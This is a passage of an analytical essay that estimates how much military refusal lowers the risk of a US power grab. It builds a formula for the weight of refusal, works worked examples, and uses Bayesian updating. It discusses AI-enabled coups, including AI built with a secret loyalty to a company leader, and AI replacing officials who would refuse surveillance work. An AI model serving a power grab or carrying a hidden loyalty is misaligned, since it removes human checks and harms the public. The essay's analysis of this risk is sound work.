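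Even the ban on troops at polling places, one of the clearest laws an officer could rely on, has a disputed exception. In 1968 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a page-and-a-half opinion that the ban did not restrict a president who had properly invoked the Insurrection Act. Orpett and colleagues find the opinion's account of the law's history inaccurate, and *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban* (Orpett 2026) rejects its conclusion. But an officer who objected on the morning of Election Day could receive the 1968 opinion within an hour, and Orpett and colleagues expect that troops would be in place long before a court could rule.

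The American calendar does help soldiers who refuse in one important case, when a president tries to stay past the end of a term. The term ends at noon on 20 January even if the election is still unsettled, and if nobody has qualified to take over, the law provides for an acting president. An incumbent who wants to stay needs other people to do something unusual before that deadline, so officers who ask for written clarification use up time the incumbent needs. Delay does much less harm to a president who only wants to keep a few seats in Congress out of opposition hands, because the disputed seats may stay empty.

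### How AI could widen the gap

Autocratic legalism takes a lot of work. Orbán's government drafted thousands of pages of new laws in its first term. Scheppele also describes how such governments wear down opponents without jailing them: critics lose their jobs, families lose benefits on technical grounds, and owners lose buildings over minor violations. Officials must find each violation and process each case, and some may object or talk to journalists.

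AI could do much of this work, and none of it needs soldiers. Suppose a government wants to search the tax and business records of 50,000 opposition donors and organisers for small offences. If each search takes a trained official 40 hours, the job would take 1,000 people a year. If AI does the searching and an official spends an hour confirming each result, 25 people could do it in the same time. Every case might rest on a real violation, which would make selective enforcement hard to prove. Davidson said on AXRP that officials with ethical standards limit what a head of state can do, and that a government could replace them with AI systems that are far less likely to refuse surveillance work.

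The opposition would have AI too. Lawyers could use it to find the pattern in 50,000 cases or to challenge a new law the day it appears. Davidson is therefore most worried about a leader who can use very powerful AI and deny it to everyone else. If both sides have similar systems, whoever holds the records, usually the government, may have the advantage.

AI could also shorten the last stage, when soldiers do receive an order. The earlier example of ten commanders assumed an even chance that military lawyers would warn all of them that an order was illegal. Suppose instead that the warning, if it has not yet arrived, has an even chance of arriving in any four-hour period. The plan needs any three of the ten commanders to comply. Each refuses with probability 0.95 after a warning and 0.65 without one.

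| Time before the operation is over | Chance that the warning arrives | Chance that at least three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 88% | 10% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 16% | 62% |

The commanders' principles are the same in every row. AI that helped staff plan an operation and issue its orders in minutes could move a crisis down the table. Military lawyers could move it back up by using AI to produce and send a warning just as fast, but they would need to prepare beforehand, and their superiors would have to allow it. Speed also leaves commanders less time to learn what other units are doing, which matters just as much in Singh's theory.

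### Deterrence by expected refusal

The best reply to all this is that refusal may do most of its work before a crisis begins. Suppose a leader values a successful power grab at 10 points and a failed one at −30, because failure means prison, and values doing nothing at 0. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30,

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. A leader who expected everyone to obey might put the chance at 80% and go ahead. If the leader expects enough refusal to lower it to 60%, there will be no attempt. Refusal would have reduced the chance of success by only a quarter, yet it would have prevented the power grab completely. No soldier would have refused anything, and historians would have nothing to record.

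Deterrence like this works before an attempt begins, but it depends on what the leader believes, which may be wrong. President Yoon expected his commanders to obey. In the example, a leader who thought that a few loyal appointees had raised the chance from 60% to 78% would make the attempt, even if the appointees were less loyal than they seemed. The attempt might then fail, but people could die before it did.

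Leaders can also respond to a reluctant army by seizing power in ways that don't require soldiers. Scheppele thinks that today's autocrats avoid tanks and mass arrests because people have learned to recognise those dangers. An army that might refuse gives them another reason to use legal means instead. If so, leaders attempt some of the slow, legal power grabs that soldiers cannot stop because the risk of refusal has deterred them from trying something faster.

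Hungary's slower route left elections in place, and the opposition eventually won one. So a forecaster should still credit military refusal with pushing some leaders towards methods that are easier to reverse. AI threatens this benefit in particular, because cheap surveillance and selective enforcement could speed up the slower route and make an opposition victory less likely.

### Looking for traces of deterrence

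Deterrence sometimes leaves evidence. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 election, he discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed forces. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to support it. He never issued the decree, and the public learned the details only because the police investigated under the next government. This is about as strong as evidence of deterrence gets, because there was a written plan, people whose troops it needed refused to support it, and no attempt followed.

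The closest American case is harder to interpret. On 18 December 2020, White House lawyers argued fiercely in the Oval Office against the plan to seize voting machines, and the army's leaders publicly ruled out a role in the election. Trump later regretted dropping the plan, which suggests that he had wanted to carry it out. But either the lawyers or the army may have stopped him, or he may have doubted that the machines would help him.

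The 2026 midterms are even harder to assess. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026) reports that election officials don't know whether their preparations deterred the federal intervention they had feared, and that decisive margins left little room to challenge the results. The Washington Spectator mentions a draft emergency order that would have asserted federal control over the election. The draft was reported in February 2026, and Trump denied the report. If the draft and the Pentagon's comments on it ever become public, they could show whether anyone asked if troops would take part, and what the answer was.

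A dropped plan is weak evidence on its own, because governments drop many plans. The evidence is stronger if the military objected first, if the leader had asked about the troops' loyalty, or if a similar plan went ahead where no troops were needed. What happens after the objectors leave is also evidence. In June 2020, Esper and Milley dissuaded Trump from sending active-duty troops into Washington. Five years later, with new leaders he had chosen in place, he sent Marines to Los Angeles. The two situations differed, but the contrast suggests that Esper and Milley had constrained him until they left.

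### Making the check act earlier

If refusal tends to come late, officers could take a smaller step sooner. Shulkitas proposes "deliberative friction", a professional duty to record a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order. The officer would put the concern in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a government department. The commander would still decide whether to go ahead, and the officer would still obey.

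The duty would apply to what Shulkitas calls constitutional corrosion, the use of lawful powers to disable or bypass an institution's constitutional function, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. A president who merely wins an argument with Congress has not done this. Shulkitas compares corrosion to welding a warship's hull, where each seam looks insignificant and the purpose is clear only once the ship is finished. One officer usually sees only one step, but if many officers record what they see, an inspector general or a congressional committee might recognise the pattern.

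This avoids much of the dispute between Schake and Parsons, since nobody disobeys. It also fits Rasmussen and Kwan's view in *Who Checks the President?* (2026) that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public are responsible for checking contentious policies, not the military. Under Shulkitas's proposal, officers would give these groups evidence and let them decide.

In the Los Angeles deployment, the duty might have let an inspector general spot the pattern within days, if the Guard commanders who lost their posts after objecting had put their concerns on file. It would have achieved almost nothing in Hungary, because the army had no part in the decisive steps.

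Written concerns also do little to solve the coordination problem, because the commander of the next brigade can't learn from a memo in an inspector general's files that anyone shares her doubts. Public statements made in advance help more. When Milley told Congress in 2020 that the military would not settle an election dispute, every officer and the president could read what he said.

A more serious danger is that the records could expose the officers most likely to refuse a later order, because Shulkitas wants each concern to be attributable. A defense secretary who obtained the records could screen officers much more effectively with them than with old remarks about diversity. Federal law already prohibits reprisals against service members who contact Congress or an inspector general, but it is hard to prove that a missed promotion was a reprisal. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues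 (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that leaders must be able to raise legal concerns without fearing retaliation. After the dismissals since 2025, many officers would probably see the duty as a risk to their careers and write as little as possible.

The proposal also depends on inspectors general being willing to act. Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025 (Shane 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the belief that he has brought inspectors general under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct", and puts much of the blame on Congress. The replacement at the Pentagon, Platte Moring, has shown some independence. According to law professor Jack Goldsmith's *Inspectors General Live!* (2026), Moring and two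 other inspectors general published a report in September 2026 that contradicted the administration's public account of the Iran war. But that was one of a series of quarterly reports, and no law requires an inspector general to publish, or even analyse, a collection of officers' constitutional concerns.

Congress could write such a law, but its recent record is discouraging. Orpett and colleagues report that in June 2026, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee blocked a Democratic measure that would have banned spending on the use of troops to seize ballots and required that Congress be told of any deployment to polling places. A committee that rejected that requirement is unlikely to act on a captain's memo about a lawful deployment. After the Republicans' losses in November, the Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more interested, though the president can veto its bills.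 Until Congress requires inspectors general to keep these records and report on them to both parties, forecasters should expect deliberative friction to produce better evidence for later investigations, but only occasionally to stop a power grab in progress.

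## Calculating how far refusal should lower the estimate

Davidson's 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States has no separate term for military refusal. A forecaster has to work out how much the 10% already reflects possible refusal, and then add a term for it.

Davidson explained the figure briefly on AXRP. He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He gave about a 40% chance that a company's leader would do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, and about a 40% chance that the plan would then work. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president might also attempt a coup. If a coup by a company and a coup by a president were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at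 least one would be 19%.

These two steps describe a coup by a company, which would require very little from soldiers. Davidson's doubts about whether it would work were mostly technical, so halving his 10% because half of all soldiers might refuse would be a mistake.

### A formula for the weight of refusal

The weight of refusal, *w*, is 0.3 if refusal stops 30 of every 100 attempts that would succeed with an obedient army. It is the product of four probabilities:

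*w* = *d* × *f* × *t* × *e*

| Input | Question | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Does the plan depend on soldiers? | Allowing for autonomous weapons and automated staff |
| *f* | Do enough of them refuse, even after the leader has tried other commanders and units? | Finding which orders American troops are bound to refuse; Comparing what US troops say with what they have done; Allowing for replaced commanders and chosen units |
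| *t* | Do they refuse in time? | Checking whether refusal would come in time |
| *e* | Does their refusal stop the power grab? | Learning from past crises in which armies were asked to take sides |

Each probability assumes the answer to every earlier question was yes. For example, *t* is the chance that refusal comes in time if enough soldiers refuse, which may be very different from the chance that a typical soldier decides quickly.

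If *s* is the chance that an attempt would succeed with everyone in the armed forces obeying, the chance that it succeeds when some may refuse is

*s* × (1 − *w*).

Defining *s* this way avoids counting the same failure twice. If Congress or the courts would stop an attempt even if the army obeyed, that failure lowers *s*. If lawmakers can stop it only because soldiers hold back, as in Seoul, the failure counts towards *w* and should not lower *s* as well.

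### Three illustrative cases

The inputs below are illustrations, not measurements. Each case starts from a 40% chance of success if everyone obeys.

| Case | *d* | *f* | *t* | *e* | *w* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blatantly illegal order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 19% |
| A gradual executive coup | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 34% |
| A gradual executive coup with automated forces | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 38% |

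In the first case, a president orders troops to fire on a peaceful crowd or arrest members of Congress. Refusal halves the chance that the attempt succeeds, which is a large effect for a single safeguard, but about one attempt in five still succeeds. The four inputs would have to average about 0.97 for refusal to stop nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

The protest crises that Croissant and colleagues studied give a rough check on *t* × *e*, because the dictators in them already needed the army. If anything, the cuts of 64% and 73% calculated earlier from those crises are probably too high, since some of the rulers were already losing. In the first case, *t* × *e* is 0.72, close to the higher of those two figures.

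In the gradual coup, the orders have a plausible legal justification and the first questionable one comes late, so *f* and *t* are both much lower. Even 0.9 for *d* may be too high. That value is reasonable only if a president who wants unchecked power will eventually need troops to remove somebody, and Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years without needing troops to do that. If *d* were 0.5, *w* would be 0.09.

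The third case changes only *d*, though automation would probably change the other inputs too. Faster operations would lower *t*, while soldiers willing to shoot down drones might raise *e*. But *w* cannot be higher than *d*, so if only three plans in ten depend on soldiers, even a perfectly principled army can stop no more than those three.

Automation raises the gradual coup's chance of success only from 34% to 38%, because refusal was already preventing little. If *d* falls to 0.3 for the blatant order, the chance of success rises from 19% to 33%.

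### Adding deterrence

Deterrence needs its own term, because *w* covers only attempts that leaders actually make. If *a* is the chance that a leader would make an attempt when expecting everyone to obey, and *g* is the fraction of those attempts that fear of refusal prevents, then

chance of a successful power grab = *a* × (1 − *g*) × *s* × (1 − *w*).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a president who expected complete obedience would attempt a power grab by giving blatantly illegal orders. With *s* at 40%, the chance of a successful power grab would be 8%. If fear of refusal prevents half of these attempts, and *w* is 0.52 for the rest, the chance falls to 1.9%. Deterrence and refusal together remove about three-quarters of the risk.

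Some of the deterred presidents may try a gradual coup instead. If half of them do, that adds a 5% chance of an attempt with a 34% chance of success, which raises the total risk by 1.7 percentage points to 3.6%. In that case, ignoring these gradual coups would understate the risk by about half.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters assess their chances before they act, so deterrence also changes which attempts occur. Suppose that, of 100 ambitious presidents, 60 have armies that would resist strongly, with a *w* of 0.6, and 40 have armies that would hardly resist, with a *w* of 0.1. The average *w* is 0.4. But if only 6 of the first group make an attempt, compared with 20 of the second, the average among actual attempts is about 0.22. A forecaster should therefore estimate how strongly the army would resist a president who has assessed it and decided to go ahead, which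 is likely to be less than it would resist a president chosen at random.

### Correcting an estimate that already includes refusal

Many forecasters start from how often democracies have broken down. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate the yearly chance of breakdown for a country with America's income, growth and political history. His estimate depends heavily on which project's ratings he uses to define a democracy.

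| Definition of breakdown | Estimated chance in one year | Chance over 25 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No longer a democracy, by the Polity ratings | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| No longer a democracy, by the V-Dem ratings | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| No longer "free", by the Freedom House ratings | 0.6% | 14% |

The Freedom House figure includes declines well short of dictatorship. Treisman also gives an estimate from a fourth set of ratings that is thousands of times lower than any of these. He warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and in an earlier article for the political science site Good Authority he pointed out that the historical pattern could change. One of his own sources, Polity, classified the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, though Treisman thinks this broke Polity's rules.

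Forecasters also have reasons to start above 1%. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman (2025) observes that the United States is by far the wealthiest country to have faced a serious threat of democratic breakdown. He still expects its wealth to protect it, but warns that the link between wealth and democratic survival may weaken. Anyone who agrees that it may weaken has reason to raise the starting figure before accounting for military refusal.

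The base rate, whatever its correct value, already includes the effect of refusal. The democracies in Treisman's data had human armies, and some leaders presumably failed, or never tried, because soldiers would not help them. A forecaster who takes the 1% and then lowers it because American troops would refuse counts the same protection twice.

The correct adjustment depends on how the weight of refusal has changed. Dividing the old estimate by (1 − old *w*) gives the risk with an army that always obeys. Multiplying the result by (1 − new *w*) puts the current amount of refusal back in:

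new estimate = old estimate × (1 − new *w*) / (1 − old *w*).

Suppose refusal used to stop 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and automation lowers this to 20%. If the risk was 1% at the old rate of refusal, it would be 5% with no refusal and 4% at the new rate, which is four times the original risk.

| Old *w* | New *w* | Risk that was 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0% |
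| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1% |

Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons matters more if soldiers' willingness to refuse orders has been a strong check on power. People who are confident that the armed forces have kept American democracy safe therefore have the most reason to worry about these weapons. If soldiers never made much difference, automation would change little, at least by removing their ability to refuse.

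Automation could weaken deterrence too, and the correction works the same way. If fear of refusal used to prevent three-quarters of possible attempts and now prevents only half, attempts double and the 4% becomes 8%.

The formula can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone estimates that the chance of a successful power grab is 30% and that *w* is 0.8. The chance without refusal would then have to be 150%, which is impossible, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

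The same calculation applies to Davidson's 10%, although he never gave the *w* it implies. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 10%, guesses that it assumes a *w* of 0.3, and thinks the right figure is 0.5. The estimate should then fall to about 7%, not 5%. It should fall by less if part of the 10% comes from coups by companies. A forecaster who agrees with 0.3 should leave the estimate at 10%, even if there is strong evidence that American troops are loyal to the Constitution.

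### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are judgements about how far a reasonable person might disagree.

| Input | Range for a blatant order | Chance of success | Range for a gradual coup | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0.3 to 1.0 | 33% to 17% | 0.3 to 1.0 | 38% to 33% |
| *f* | 0.4 to 0.95 | 30% to 15% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 37% to 30% |
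| *t* | 0.5 to 1.0 | 28% to 17% | 0.2 to 0.9 | 37% to 29% |
| *e* | 0.5 to 0.95 | 27% to 15% | 0.4 to 0.9 | 36% to 32% |

For a blatant order, dependence on soldiers matters most, followed closely by whether enough of them refuse. For a gradual coup, timing matters most, but no single input changes the answer by more than about nine percentage points.

In the gradual case, the 40% starting figure, which is the chance of success with an obedient army, matters more than any of these. If it were 20%, a gradual coup would succeed 17% of the time, and if it were 60%, 51% of the time. A forecaster mainly worried about a gradual coup will therefore learn more from studying Congress, the courts and elections than from another survey of soldiers.

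### Updating on a public refusal

Suppose the president orders the army to take ballots from county officials who are still counting them, and the general in charge refuses on live television. How much should this change the forecast?

Before the news, the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the army is reliable, meaning that *f* is 0.9 for an order like this. Otherwise *f* is 0.5. The average is 0.8, as in the first case. A general in a reliable army would refuse publicly 60% of the time, since some would resign or delay instead. In an unreliable army, 20% would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the army is reliable rises to

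0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 90%.

The average *f* rises from 0.80 to 0.86, *w* rises from 0.52 to 0.56, and the president's chance of success falls from 19% to 18%. The true fall might be larger, because a public refusal could also make other officers refuse sooner. If the general had not refused publicly, the chance that the army is reliable would have fallen to 60%, and the president's chance of success would have risen to 21%.

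But the forecaster has also learned that the president gave the order. If this raises the chance of a serious attempt from 5% to 40%, the overall risk rises from about 1% to 7%, even though the refusal is good news about the army. A forecaster who updated only on the general's refusal would lower the estimate when they should raise it.

### Weighting the cases by date

Forecasts for the next three years and the next 30 need different values of *w*, because the military will probably depend less on soldiers later. Suppose that 30% of attempts involve blatant orders and 70% are gradual coups. Before automation, the average *w* is 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 0.27. If automation then cuts *d* from 0.9 to 0.3 for both kinds of attempt, the average falls by two-thirds, to about 0.09.

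| Forecast | Share of attempts after automation | Average *w* | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 3 years, with no automation | 0% | 0.27 | 29% |
| Next 30 years, with an even chance of automation in year 10 or not at all | 33% | 0.21 | 32% |
| Next 30 years, with automation in year 12 | 60% | 0.16 | 34% |
| The same, with leaders more likely to try after automation | 80% | 0.12 | 35% |

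The first three rows assume that an attempt is equally likely in every year. That may be too optimistic for the longer forecasts, since a leader who fears refusal has a reason to wait until machines can replace soldiers. Davidson's view that most of the risk comes from much stronger AI is another reason to think attempts are more likely in later years.

The second row shows why a forecaster should not use only the most likely date. Someone who thinks automation may never come should also calculate *w* for that possibility, then average the results, weighting each possibility by the number of attempts it would involve.

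### Common errors

If a survey finds that 80% of troops would refuse an illegal order, that figure is at best evidence about *f*, and the other three inputs still apply. A forecaster who cut the risk by 80% because of the survey would put the chance of success in the first case at 8% instead of 19%.

Treating linked factors as independent can also make the estimate wrong. An army that is united against the president will probably refuse in larger numbers, sooner and to greater effect. Suppose *f*, *t* and *e* are equally likely to be all 0.9 or all 0.3. Each averages 0.6, and multiplying these averages by a *d* of 0.9 gives a *w* of 0.19. Calculating *w* for each case and then averaging gives the correct figure, 0.34. Multiplication also gives 0.34 if each factor is estimated conditional on the ones before it. That leaves *f* at 0.6 but raises *t* to 0.75 and *e* to 0.84, because learning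 that enough soldiers have refused is evidence that the army is united.

Links can also make refusal weaker than it looks. Officers may refuse readily only when an order is blatant, and a careful president may not give a blatant order until it is too late for refusal to matter. Suppose there is an even chance that *f* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.2, or the other way round. Both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true product is 0.16 in either case. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related criticism of a model in which several layers of protection guard humanity against an AI catastrophe, arguing that the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

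Splitting an event into many stages can mislead even someone who knows all this, because people tend to choose middling probabilities and find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put his overall chance at 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

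In the formula for *w*, the same habit makes refusal look too weak and the power grab too likely to succeed. Four inputs of 0.7 give a *w* of 0.24. If a sceptic splits each question in two and answers 0.7 to all eight, *w* falls to 0.06 without any new evidence. But the method has defenders. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and a commenter recalled that the best forecasters in one large tournament used the method all the time. A sensible precaution is to guess *w* directly before multiplying, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

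Yudkowsky also warns against overlooking other possible ways to reach the same result. The formula assumes that refusal fails if it comes too late, but an army might reverse a power grab months afterwards. If late refusal still works 20% of the time in the gradual coup, *w* is 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.20 instead of 0.16.

Finally, a single number can hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) recommends rating the strength of the evidence for an outcome and the evidence against it separately, and counting the remainder as ignorance. One forecaster might set *f* at 0.8 because the evidence for refusal has a strength of 0.8 and the evidence against it has a strength of 0.2. Another might rate them at 0.4 and 0.1, leave 0.5 for ignorance, and also arrive at 0.8, because the evidence for refusal is still four times as strong as the evidence against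 it. The second forecaster should expect to change the estimate much more when new evidence arrives.

The second description fits the evidence about American troops better, because nobody has seen them receive a series of blatantly illegal domestic orders. A forecaster should therefore give ranges. For the blatant order, the inputs might reasonably be as low as 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which give a *w* of 0.14 and a 34% chance of success. They might also be as high as 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, which give a *w* of 0.73 and an 11% chance of success. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but this is more likely than it would be if they were independent.
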